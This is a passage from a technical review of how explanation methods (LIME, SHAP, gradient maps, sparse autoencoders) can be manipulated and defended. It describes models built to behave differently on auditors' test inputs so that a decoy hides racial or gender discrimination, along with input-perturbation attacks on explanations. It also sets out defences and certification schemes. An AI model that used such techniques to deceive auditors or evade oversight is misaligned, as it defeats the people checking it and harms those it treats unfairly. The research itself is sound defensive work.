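- COMPAS covers 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, each labelled as a high or low risk of reoffending. The sensitive feature is race, and 51.4% of the defendants are African American.
- Communities and Crime covers 1,994 US communities, labelled by whether their rate of violent crime is above the median. The sensitive feature is the white share of the population.
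- German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants, labelled as good or bad customers. The sensitive feature is gender, and 69% of the applicants are men.

The model written for each dataset decides by race or gender alone. The COMPAS model rates every African-American defendant as high risk and everyone else as low risk. LIME and SHAP both correctly identify the sensitive feature in these plain versions.

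Slack and colleagues then altered the models so that they still made the same decisions about real cases but based their outputs for artificial inputs on a decoy, a harmless-looking feature. For COMPAS and for Communities and Crime, the decoys were one or two invented columns unrelated to race. For German Credit, the decoy was an existing field, the loan rate as a percentage of income. They explained the altered models' decisions on the tenth of each dataset set aside for testing.

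Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) later repeated the attacks in *Rule of Thumb* to test a defence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the explanation no longer ranked race or gender first.

| Dataset | Decoys | LIME, 2020 | LIME, 2026 | SHAP, 2020 | SHAP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 98 |
| COMPAS | 2 | nearly all | 99.7 | 67 | 65 |
| Communities and Crime | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
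| Communities and Crime | 2 | nearly all | 100 | 71 | 99 |
| German Credit | 1 | 91 | 100 | 85 | 100 |

With one decoy, LIME's explanations gave almost no sign of the sensitive feature, which ranked second or third only about as often as any other feature. For one COMPAS defendant, the attack changed the coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0 and the decoy's from 0 to 0.42. Running LIME again would not have raised suspicion, because it would normally have shown the same decoy.

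An invented column of random values might make an auditor suspicious, so German Credit is the more realistic test. The attack worked nearly as well there.

### What the attack costs the company

The altered model must also make the decisions the company wants. The models built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the original discriminatory models on 100% of real test cases. Those built to fool SHAP matched the originals less often (91% for COMPAS, 80% for German Credit and 75% for Communities and Crime) because they misclassified some real cases as artificial.

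If the decoy is a coin flip, it agrees with the race rule half the time. A model that disagrees with the race rule on 25% of communities must then be using the decoy for about half of all communities. The decoy determined the outcome for those communities, so SHAP correctly ranked it first. The 100% figure for SHAP on that dataset therefore overstates how often SHAP's explanations were wrong.

This loss of agreement may not be inherent to the attack, though. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, repeated the attack on the same datasets. Their models built to fool SHAP agreed with the original models on 97–99% of communities, 91–93% of defendants and 83% of loan applicants.

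### Other checks an auditor could run

The models in these experiments are extreme. Without using any explanation method, an auditor who counted decisions by race would see that the COMPAS model rates all African-American defendants as high risk and nobody else. The attack is more of a threat where auditors have no data on race, or where the bias is subtle enough for a company to blame it on legitimate features. Counting may not always be enough. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) describes an attack that pushes standard fairness metrics towards a chosen value, using small shuffles designed to look like natural variation in a model's scores. The attack also distorts the importance that SHAP gives to protected features.

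Many faithfulness tests also feed the model altered inputs, so the same trick can work on them. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack and scored the resulting explanations. In one case, PGI, a widely used score that perturbs the features an explanation ranks highest, rated an explanation naming the decoy above the correct one. The paper's own measure, AXE, always scored the correct explanation higher.

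### Why Slack and colleagues call LIME more vulnerable

Slack and colleagues conclude that LIME is more vulnerable than SHAP. Their attack on LIME hid the sensitive feature more completely and did not change any real decisions.

One reason is that LIME's artificial inputs are easier to recognise than SHAP's, which mix the person's own values with background values and can look fairly ordinary. In Carmichael and Scheirer's repeat, the deceptive models distinguished real inputs from artificial ones with 99% accuracy for LIME but only 71–85% for SHAP.

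Another reason is that SHAP is additive, meaning that the scores for each prediction have to add up to a fixed total. When no single feature is clearly the most informative, this requirement tends to spread the scores over several features. In a hypothetical example, the scores for a defendant have to add up to 0.5 and the disguise leaves race with 0.2. A single decoy gets the other 0.3 and takes first place. Two equally important decoys get 0.15 each, which puts race back in first place although its own score has not changed. This could explain why adding a second decoy made the attack on SHAP less successful on COMPAS.

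LIME's scores don't have to add up to the output, so nothing stops race from falling to zero.

### Why the comparison depends on the attack

Slack and colleagues also varied how well the COMPAS model could recognise artificial inputs, measured by F1, and recorded how often the explanations still ranked race first. SHAP's explanations began to go wrong at an F1 of about 0.45 and got worse gradually. LIME's began to go wrong at a higher F1 but failed almost completely above 0.8. SHAP is therefore easier to fool when the attacker's model recognises artificial inputs poorly, but LIME is easier to fool when it recognises them well. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated this test in *SHLIME* and got nearly identical curves.

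The size of the gap between LIME and SHAP also changes with the set-up. Slack and colleagues found gaps in four of the five experiments, including the one with COMPAS and two decoys. In the 2026 repeat, only that experiment showed a gap of more than four percentage points, and LIME did no better than SHAP in any experiment.

The attacks in the table were also tailored to the method under test. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, but models built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. A company that doesn't know which method the regulator will use would therefore do better to target SHAP. A regulator who runs both has some protection.

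Changing a method's settings helped much less. The attack on LIME worked equally well over a wide range of kernel widths and with a different measure of distance. Slack and colleagues used K-Means averages as SHAP's background data, and changing the number of averages from 10 to 5 or 15 made no difference. A background of zeros made the attack more effective. Slack and colleagues did not report testing a background of real people's records, which would probably have made the artificial inputs harder to recognise.

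Replacing LIME and SHAP with a different kind of explanation does not reliably solve the problem. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) attacks counterfactual explanations, which tell people what they would need to change to get a better outcome. With one such method on the Communities and Crime dataset, the required change appeared almost equal for the protected group (35.7) and everyone else (35.3). A small hidden adjustment to the input cut the figure for everyone else to 1.8. An auditor who didn't know about the adjustment would have thought the model fair.

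### More realistic artificial inputs

Many early defences try to remove the difference that the attack exploits. The 2023 survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* lists versions of SHAP that draw replacement values from similar people or from statistical look-alikes of the data, and a version of LIME that lets the user rule out unrealistic changes. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that this version of LIME needs an expert to write the rules and works only on discrete data.

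Their own defence compares the model's answer to each artificial input with its answers to the most similar real cases in a sample the auditor collected. If the answers often conflict, the auditor has reason to suspect deception. The auditor can also discard the suspicious inputs and compute the explanation from the rest. On COMPAS, this put race back among the top features.

Carmichael and Scheirer report detecting every attack without a false alarm, but for LIME this depended on a very precise threshold. Honest models had detection scores of up to 0.11 and deceptive ones started at 0.12, so an auditor who had not seen both sets of scores would have had little chance of choosing the right threshold. The margin for SHAP was much wider, with honest models at 0.00 or below and deceptive ones at 0.12 or above.

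They did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it. Their experiments use the original attack, and they assume that the company doesn't know which explanation method the auditor will use or when the audit will take place. There is some reason to expect the defence to work against an informed attacker too, because a model that can't distinguish real inputs from artificial ones can't treat them differently. How closely artificial inputs can resemble real ones probably depends on the data, since producing a realistic applicant with 10 features is much easier than producing one with 500.

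### SHLIME

Chauhan and colleagues combined LIME and SHAP into a method called SHLIME because the two fail in different circumstances. SHLIME multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. On COMPAS, SHLIME's accuracy at naming race stayed above 0.8 until the model's F1 score for detecting artificial inputs reached about 0.75, and then fell more gradually than LIME's.

That is a modest improvement, because LIME alone also held up until about 0.75 in their repeat of the original experiment. The most dangerous attackers are well above that level, since it is evidently not hard to recognise LIME's inputs with 99% accuracy.

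Multiplying the scores also discards information. SHAP scores can be negative, although Chauhan and colleagues say they lie between 0 and 1. If race scores −0.4 under LIME and −0.3 under SHAP, the product is +0.12, which no longer shows that race lowered the output. The products also don't add up to the model's output, so SHLIME loses the property that gave SHAP some of its resistance.

Chauhan and colleagues tested SHLIME on models built to fool LIME or SHAP separately, not on any built to fool SHLIME itself. They acknowledge that this prevents a fair comparison with either method. A company that knew its model would be checked with SHLIME would try to fool both methods at once. This may well be feasible, because some models built to fool SHAP also fool LIME.

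### Rule of Thumb

Rawal and colleagues avoid artificial inputs altogether. Their method, Rule of Thumb, needs only a record of real cases and the decisions that the model made about them. It fits one simple model to the whole record:

$$C(x)\approx F\Bigl(\sum_{j\in J} f_j(x_j)+G\Bigr)$$

Here $C(x)$ is the decision in case $x$, $J$ is any subset of the features, $f_j(x_j)$ is the score for feature $j$, $G$ is the baseline when nothing is known about the case, and $F$ turns the total into a probability. During fitting, the program hides random sets of features so that the scores give a reasonable guess no matter how many features are known. A feature gets a large score if knowing its value changes our best guess about the decision.

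On COMPAS, knowing that a defendant is African American makes the discriminatory model's decision almost certain, while the decoy's value is no help in predicting it. The calculation doesn't use the model's behaviour on artificial inputs. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method correctly ranked race or gender first. Rule of Thumb has two figures because Rawal and colleagues tested it on both the model built to fool LIME and the one built to fool SHAP.

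| Dataset | Decoys | LIME | SHAP | Rule of Thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 100 / 100 |
| COMPAS | 2 | 0.3 | 35 | 100 / 100 |
| Communities and Crime | 1 | 0 | 4 | 89.5 / 90.5 |
| Communities and Crime | 2 | 0 | 1 | 91 / 90 |
| German Credit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 / 100 |

Even when Rule of Thumb missed the sensitive feature, it never put a decoy first.

The results against this attack are strong, but the task was easy because a single feature determined almost every real decision. Any reasonable search for associations in the record should find that feature. A lender that gave gender a small weight alongside twenty other features would be a harder test.

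Rawal and colleagues did not test Rule of Thumb against an attack designed for it. They describe the method as invulnerable to attacks that work on other explainers, and this is fair when those attacks depend on artificial inputs. A company that knew how the method worked would look for weaknesses in the record of decisions instead, and if it chose which decisions to hand over, it could leave out the most revealing ones.

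It could also exploit correlated features. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's example, two features always have the same value, so records of real decisions can't show which one the model uses. An auditor could find out by changing one feature at a time, but Rule of Thumb excludes such changes in order to resist decoys.

A high score also doesn't prove that the model uses a feature. Rule of Thumb can even score features that the model never receives. Rawal and colleagues used it to score race, gender and political orientation in a language model's decisions about résumés, although the model was given only a summary of each résumé. All three scores were negligible. A regulator can use such scores to check whether outcomes differ by group, but they don't show what the model computes.

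### EnsembleSHAP

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee, but against a different threat and for only one kind of model. The attacker changes part of an input, such as a few words in a text, to cause a wrong prediction while keeping the explanation from pointing to the changed words.

The guarantee applies to models that use the random subspace method. Such a model takes many random subsets of an input's features, has a base model make a prediction from each subset, and goes with the majority. EnsembleSHAP computes its scores from the same votes:

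$$\alpha_i=\frac{1}{d}\Pr\bigl(h(z)=\hat y \mid x_i\in z\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $z$ is a random subset, $h(z)$ is the base model's vote on it, and $\hat y$ is the winning prediction. A word scores highly if the base model usually votes for $\hat y$ on the subsets that contain it.

Suppose 70% of the subsets vote that a review is positive and 30% that it is negative. To reverse the result, the attacker has to flip the votes of at least 20% of all subsets, and can only flip those that contain a changed word. The changed words therefore appear in many subsets that vote for the new winner, which raises the words' scores. Wang and Jia use this to calculate a minimum number of changed features that must be among the top-scored features whenever an attack succeeds.

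Tests of the method used photos divided into small patches, with explanations that listed the top 5% of patches. On the ImageNette dataset, the guarantee covered on average 96% of the altered patches when the attacker could change one patch, and 84% when the attacker could change five. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 90% and 64%. The models had to vote on subsets containing only 5% of each photo, and on CIFAR-10 they classified 72% of unaltered photos correctly, far below what ordinary image classifiers achieve. The guarantees are also statistical, because the program samples the subsets instead of checking all of them.

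EnsembleSHAP has the best defense against an attacker who knows exactly how the method works, because its guarantee covers any attacker who changes no more than the stated number of features. SHLIME and Rule of Thumb have no such guarantee.

However, the guarantee does not cover the company in Slack and colleagues' experiment, which builds a deceptive model without changing the input. It also can't be applied to an ordinary neural network or an ensemble of decision trees that uses all the features at once.

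The voting design might still make that company's deception harder. LIME and SHAP test a model on inputs it would never receive in normal use. A random subspace model, however, bases its real decisions on votes over incomplete inputs, and EnsembleSHAP uses those same votes to explain the decisions. If the base model ignored race whenever some features were missing, the real decisions would ignore race too. Wang and Jia did not test this, and an outside auditor would still have to verify that the deployed model decides by vote.

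## Small input changes that alter the explanation but not the prediction

The company in Slack and colleagues' experiment had to build a special model to mislead its auditors. Someone who controls only the input can also mislead the reader of an explanation, by making a change too small to notice that alters the explanation but not the prediction. This could be someone who sends a photo, or someone whose post a moderation system flags for human review. Researchers first demonstrated such changes on image classifiers.

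### Moving the highlights on a photo

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photos that a network classified correctly and searched for small changes that would disturb the explanation. For each photo $x$ they looked for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\bigl(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i|\delta_i|\le\epsilon$$

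and leaves the predicted label alone. Here $I$ is the map of attributions, $D$ is the difference between two maps, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. Their program moved the photo in up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that increased $D$, and kept the version with the most altered map.

They used several definitions of $D$. One lowered the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, another shifted the map's centre of mass, and a third pushed the attributions into a chosen region. Using the third, they moved the explanation of a photo of a trailer truck from the truck to a cloud above it for plain gradients, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to disturb.

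Ghorbani and colleagues also tested random noise of the same size as the attacks. At $\epsilon=8$, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, noise alone left less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in place, so most of the possible loss of overlap can occur without an attack. But the noise hardly changed the overall shape of the map, while the attacks moved the highlighted area to another part of the picture. Top-k overlap over single pixels exaggerates the change a person would see, and the shift in the map's centre of mass tracked visible changes better.

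Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new explanation freely. They altered a photo $x$ into $x'$ by minimising

$$\lVert h(x')-h^t\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $h$ is the explanation, $h^t$ the map the attacker wants, $g$ the network's output, and $\gamma$ the weight on keeping that output fixed. In one example a photo of a dog gets the explanation of a photo of a cat. In another, the map spells out a sentence announcing that somebody has manipulated it.

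The attack was tested on 100 photos for each of six explanation methods, including plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP. The predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs typically changed by about 0.001. The attack requires the network's weights because it calculates how changing each pixel affects the explanation.

### Why the attributions change so quickly

The inputs that get the same output from the network form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. An attacker who moves the input along this surface keeps the output constant, but the gradient changes direction wherever the surface curves. In two dimensions, a step of 0.1 along a circle of radius 10 turns the gradient by about half a degree, while the same step along a circle of radius 0.1 turns it by 57 degrees.

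Dombrowski and colleagues turn this into a bound for gradients scaled to length one:

$$\lVert h(p)-h(p_0)\rVert\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)$$

Here $p$ and $p_0$ are two nearby inputs with the same output, $d$ is the distance between them along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature nearby. Common image networks use ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Each unit puts a kink in the surface, where the curvature is infinite.

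The number of inputs matters too. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a single unit with output $g(w\cdot x)$, where $w$ holds the weights and $g$ is a curved function. A small change $\delta$ alters each gradient score, relative to its old value, by

$$\frac{(w\cdot\delta)\,g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)} .$$

If the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w\cdot\delta$ is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For $d$ equal weights whose squares add up to one, that sum is $\sqrt d$, which is 10 for 100 inputs and almost 390 for the 150,000 colour values of a typical photo. Many invisible changes therefore add up to a large one, and smaller photos, which have fewer inputs, were in fact harder to attack.

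The example falls a little short because it changes every score by the same factor, which leaves the pixels' ranking unchanged. Changing the ranking requires a network with many units whose slopes change by different amounts.

### Smoothing

If kinks cause the problem, rounding them off should help. Dombrowski and colleagues compute the explanation on a copy of the network in which each ReLU gives way to a smooth curve,

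$$\text{softplus}_\beta(x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\bigl(1+e^{\beta x}\bigr).$$

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of its smooth version, softplus, rises gradually. With $\beta=1$, it goes from 0.12 at $x=-2$ to 0.88 at $x=2$. The explanation is computed with the smooth version, but the prediction still comes from the original network. For all six methods, lowering $\beta$ to around one recovered the original explanation maps from manipulated photos.

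SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, gave similar protection but needs 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. Dombrowski and colleagues attacked both smoothed methods directly and found them substantially harder to manipulate than the originals, though not immune.

This protection makes the map somewhat less faithful, because it now describes a slightly different network. In a network made only of such units and weighted sums, the gradient becomes the same for every input as $\beta$ approaches zero. Enough smoothing would therefore produce nearly the same result as the constant explanation.

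### A comparison of many methods

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, compared ten explanation methods on faithfulness and then tested whether small input changes could manipulate them. They needed a new measure of faithfulness because the usual one was unreliable. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos, deleting a random tenth of each photo lowered the network's confidence by 65 percentage points. Deleting the tenth that an explanation method ranked highest lowered it by only 27 to 53 points, depending on the method. Photos with holes look unlike the training photos, so the network's confidence falls whatever the holes cover.

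He and colleagues therefore use three tests that delete nothing. For two of them, they plant a trigger, such as a white square in the corner of a photo, and train the network to give a fixed answer when the square is present. The first test checks whether the explanation shifts to the square as the network learns to use it. The second reveals the square bit by bit and checks whether the explanation changes in step with the network's confidence. The third has no trigger and checks whether explanations stabilize as ordinary training does. Each test yields a correlation, and the average of the three is the faithfulness score. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients scored 0.62 and LIME 0.51. Occlusion, which slides a mask across the photo and records the change in output, scored 0.71.

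For the manipulation test, they used Dombrowski and colleagues' attack to try to move every explanation into a square in the top left corner. They report that the attack worked on most methods, that black-box methods were harder to manipulate than white-box ones, and that more faithful methods required larger changes to the photo.

The last two findings are weaker than they seem because He and colleagues directly attacked only plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. They tested one variant of Integrated Gradients on photos altered to fool Integrated Gradients, and every other method on photos altered to fool plain gradients. LIME doesn't use gradients, so there is no particular reason why photos altered to change gradients should affect it. LIME withstood these photos on CIFAR-10, but it might not withstand an attack designed for it.

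The link between faithfulness and the size of the change needed to alter an explanation rests on one comparison, in which Integrated Gradients needed larger changes than plain gradients. Ghorbani and colleagues also found Integrated Gradients harder to attack, so the difference is probably real. But Integrated Gradients averages slopes, which is a kind of smoothing, and the smoothing, rather than faithfulness, could explain its resistance. The other results point the opposite way. Anchor and LIME resisted the borrowed photos best, yet Anchor, which explains a prediction by a rule and has a formal stability guarantee, had a faithfulness score of only 0.23.

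### Attacking LIME on text

An attack on LIME doesn't need gradients. It can try changes one at a time and keep those that work. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, built such an attack for text, called XAIFooler:

1. Set aside the words that LIME ranks highest, along with common words such as "the".
2. Sort the remaining words by how much the prediction changes when each one is missing.
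3. Replace each word in turn with a near-synonym, run LIME again, and keep the replacement that changes the explanation most, provided the predicted class stays the same.
4. Stop after replacing a tenth of the words, or three words if the text is short.

In one patient's description of symptoms, XAIFooler replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently". The classifier still predicted peptic ulcers, but the word "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third to eleventh place in the explanation.

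LIME's sampling noise can also change the ranking of words even when the text is unchanged, so Burger and colleagues measured that effect first. They then ran the attack on three language models and three collections of text: film reviews, symptom descriptions and short messages labelled for gender bias. The table shows the share of top-ranked words that stayed in the top group, averaged over the three models. The top group had five, three or two words, depending on the length of the texts.

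| Texts | Average length in words | Text unchanged | Random replacements | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 230 | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| Symptom descriptions | 29 | 83% | 81% | 71% |
| Short messages | 11 | 90% | 75% | 73% |

Over all nine combinations, 27% of the top words dropped out after XAIFooler's attack, but 15% also dropped out when the text stayed the same, so more than half of the apparent damage is noise. A test without this baseline would rate any noisy method as easy to manipulate, even if the choice of words had no effect on it. Burger and colleagues similarly criticize an earlier attack on LIME for using only 500 samples per explanation, which greatly overstated LIME's weakness.

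In the short messages, random word replacements altered LIME's explanations almost as much as deliberately chosen ones, which suggests that LIME's explanations of such messages are sensitive to rewording in general. The random replacements also changed the meaning somewhat more. Choosing the words deliberately made more difference in the longer texts.

Even the remaining 12 points may include some noise. XAIFooler runs LIME after every trial replacement and keeps the most altered explanation, so it tends to select runs in which random variation added to the change. Suppose reruns of an unchanged text keep 85% of the top words on average, with a roughly normal distribution and a standard deviation of 10 points. The worst of 50 reruns would keep only about 62%. A fair comparison would use the worst of as many reruns of the unchanged text as the attack used, or rerun LIME on the final altered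 text before scoring it.

### Ranking methods by the fewest changes needed

XAIFooler replaces as many words as its limit allows and then measures how much the explanation has changed. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025) instead proposes fixing how much the explanation must change and counting the fewest word replacements needed to get there. An explanation method that changes that much after one replacement would rank below one that needs five. The count is easy to understand, and it matters to an attacker because every extra replacement makes the text more suspicious.

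This is so far only a proposal for a ranking, because Burger and Walter applied it only to LIME, with 20 texts from each of two collections. The count also depends on how similarity between explanations is measured. For symptom descriptions, they counted an attack as successful once the similarity between the two explanations fell to 50%. Every attack succeeded under one similarity measure, but only 30% did under another. The fewest changes needed in any text ranged from one to five. A companion paper, *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025), is about the effect of the similarity measure.

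The results also depend on how well the attacker searches for changes. By one measure, a simple word-by-word search succeeded on 22% of the symptom descriptions, while a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the best of them, succeeded on 50%. Any count is therefore the fewest changes that somebody has found, and a weak search makes an explanation method look more robust than it is.

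Burger and Walter's tables include no figures for reruns of the unchanged text, which could matter a great deal when as few as one word is replaced. In one of their examples, replacing "really" with "truly" in a patient's complaint lowered the similarity to 49%. The measure they used, rank-biased overlap with a parameter of 0.5, gives half its weight to the first word. If the top two words trade places and the rest of the list stays the same, the similarity drops to about 50%. Two nearly tied words could trade places in any rerun, and the drop would then be wrongly attributed to the synonym.

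### When the model itself changes sharply

A large change in the explanation counts as a fault in all these experiments, though Ghorbani and colleagues themselves doubt that the explanation method is at fault. The gradient correctly measures how the network responds at a given input, both before and after the attack. The two maps differ because the network responds differently at the two inputs.

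In a hypothetical credit model, an applicant's risk score equals the larger of two debts. If the debts are 1.01 and 1.00, the score is 1.01 and only the first debt affects it, so the gradient is $(1,0)$. If 0.01 moves from the first debt to the second, the score is still 1.01 but the gradient is $(0,1)$. The explanation has reversed, and it is correct both times. A method that always credited the first debt would be stable but wrong about the second case.

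Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, raise this objection against a common score, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input and takes the worst case nearby:

$$\max_{\tilde x\text{ near }x}\frac{\lVert s(x)-s(\tilde x)\rVert}{\lVert x-\tilde x\rVert}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the explanation of input $x$, and lower scores are better. In the example with two debts, the correct gradient scores 100 on this pair, and the method that always attributes the prediction to the first debt scores 0.

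Researchers usually respond by measuring the change in the explanation against the model's behaviour. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) does this with a metric called relative stability, which can use the model's internal representations of the input. These representations are useful here because the attacks deliberately keep the output fixed, so the output alone can't show whether the model processes the altered input differently.

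Xu-Darme and colleagues take another route. They use each explanation to make a straight-line forecast of the model's output near the input,

$$E_x(z)=s(x)\cdot(z-x)+g(x),$$

where $g$ is the model's output and $z$ is any nearby point. Then they compare the forecasts from two neighbouring inputs at the point halfway between them, and divide the disagreement by the distance between the inputs. In the debt example the halfway point has two debts of 1.005. The correct gradients forecast a score of 1.005 from both sides, so their disagreement is zero. The method that always credits the first debt forecasts 1.005 from one side and 1.015 from the other, which gives it a score of about 0.7.

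The test of both scores used 50 photos and included, as a check, a fake method that returns the same map for every photo. The table gives averages over photos, for neighbours chosen where the network's output changes sharply. Grad-CAM highlights coarse regions using a late layer of the network.

| Method | Change relative to the input (lower is better) | Disagreement between forecasts (lower is better) |
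|---|---|---|
| Fake constant map | 0.00 | 3.18 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.79 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8.99 | 0.24 |
| Plain gradients | 10.51 | 0.39 |
| SmoothGrad | 38.77 | 0.59 |

The constant map drops from first place to last, and Integrated Gradients ranks first, although scores vary so much between photos that its lead over plain gradients is uncertain. SmoothGrad's poor result in the first column is odd, because Dombrowski and colleagues found it to be a good defence. Xu-Darme and colleagues averaged only ten noisy copies per map, so two SmoothGrad maps of the same photo would differ even if the input did not change. Dividing that difference by a very small input change makes it look much larger. This may be another case of noise that a rerun baseline would have revealed.

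Neither column directly measures how easily an explanation can be manipulated, because the neighbours were chosen to lower the network's output, not to distort the explanation. The forecasts also treat attributions as slopes, although SHAP scores are not slopes.

The reply is convincing as a way to compare methods, because a method shouldn't be ranked lower for accurately describing a model that is sensitive to small input changes. But the person reading the explanation can still be misled. A doctor whose attention moves to the wrong part of a scan is misled even if the map correctly reports the network's gradients there, and an attacker can exploit the model's own sensitivity as easily as a flaw in the method. For text, it is still unclear how much of the change comes from the model and how much from the method. Burger and colleagues did not test whether the language models relied on different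 words after the replacements, so some of the changes they attribute to LIME may be accurate.

### Certified explanations

Failed attacks can't prove that a method is safe, because a better attack may exist. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) offers a guarantee that holds against every sufficiently small change to a photo. This guarantee works with any attribution method for images, whereas EnsembleSHAP's requires a model that decides by vote.

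Their program makes 100 copies of the photo with random noise added and computes the explanation of each. In every explanation it marks the top $K$ percent of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant. A pixel gets a certificate if it has the same label with a probability above a threshold $\tau$, which the program estimates from the copies. Otherwise the program abstains and leaves the pixel grey. A certified label can't change as long as the total change to the photo, measured as straight-line distance, stays below

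$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, $R$ is about 0.10. Because the program works from a sample of copies, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence and not with certainty.

A radius of 0.10 is very small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who stays within it can change one value of one pixel by about 25 steps on the 255-step scale, or about 650 of the photo's 150,000 values by one step each. Changing every value by 8 steps, the limit in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment, is a distance of about 12, more than a hundred times the radius. More noise would enlarge the radius, but for most methods it also reduced the number of certified pixels.

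The certificate also applies to a cruder explanation than the original. The reader learns that a pixel is reliably in the top 10%, for example, but not how large its score is or how it compares with other pixels in the group. Repeating the procedure for several values of $K$ and overlaying the maps recovers a rough ranking. The grey pixels are a useful addition, since an ordinary map does not show which parts would stay the same under a small change to the input.

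Anani and colleagues ran their certification on 12 methods, using five image networks and 100 photos. LRP and RISE, which hides random parts of the photo and averages the results, had the best balance of certified pixels, faithfulness and ability to locate the right object. At the level of single pixels, plain gradients got very few certificates and Integrated Gradients got almost none, although Integrated Gradients had resisted Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks better than the two methods it was compared with. When Anani and colleagues instead computed plain gradients at the last layer of one network, nearly every pixel was certified, but the maps showed much the same grid pattern for every photo and located the right object no better than chance.

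## Sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds

LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients score parts of the input. A sparse autoencoder instead describes what happens inside a language model. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a layer of the model produces a list of numbers, 768 of them in the small model GPT-2. The single numbers rarely mean anything by themselves. The autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

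$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the model's list, $z$ has one number per dictionary entry, $\sigma$ sets most of those numbers to zero, and $\hat h$ is the rebuilt list. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$ to bring $\hat h$ close to $h$. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature, although it is a direction in the model's internal activity, not part of the input. A person or another language model then reads the texts that activate a feature and labels it, for example as "adverbs of frequency".

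The two best-known designs use different activation functions $\sigma$. ReLU autoencoders keep every positive number, and a penalty during training makes most activations zero. TopK autoencoders keep only the $k$ largest numbers.

A trained autoencoder always gives the same features for the same text. The randomness comes from its training, which starts from random weights. A repeated run therefore means training a new autoencoder with a different seed on the same language model.

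### How many features two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds. Features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them across autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They matched the encoder weights and the decoder weights separately, and counted a feature as shared only if it got the same partner both times with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees).

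On the small language model Pythia 160M, two autoencoders with 32,768 features shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the overlap was only 30%. Almost none of this overlap is due to chance. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one autoencoder's dictionary, and no features matched at the 0.7 similarity threshold.

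The share of features found in only one autoencoder fell slowly as more autoencoders were trained. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had labels that predicted their activity well. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but its cosine similarity to its partner in another run was only 0.10.

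The 30% overlap depends on how the sparse autoencoders are set up and trained. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries or more active features, and more overlap after longer training. Lim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with three seeds on an even smaller Pythia model. With 64 active features per token, 64% of features reappeared in both other runs, but only 3% did with 256. Most features in the runs with 256 never fired, and only about 16% of those that did fire reappeared.

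Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that consistency is attainable, reporting an average similarity of 0.80 between matched TopK features on Pythia 160M. This conflicts less with the 42% than it seems to, because a high average can include a minority of features with no real counterpart. In their data, about one feature in six had a similarity below 0.58 to its partner. They also used half as many features and chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results.

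### Stable and unstable features

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. For every feature in one run, they computed the share of the other 95 runs that contained a similar feature:

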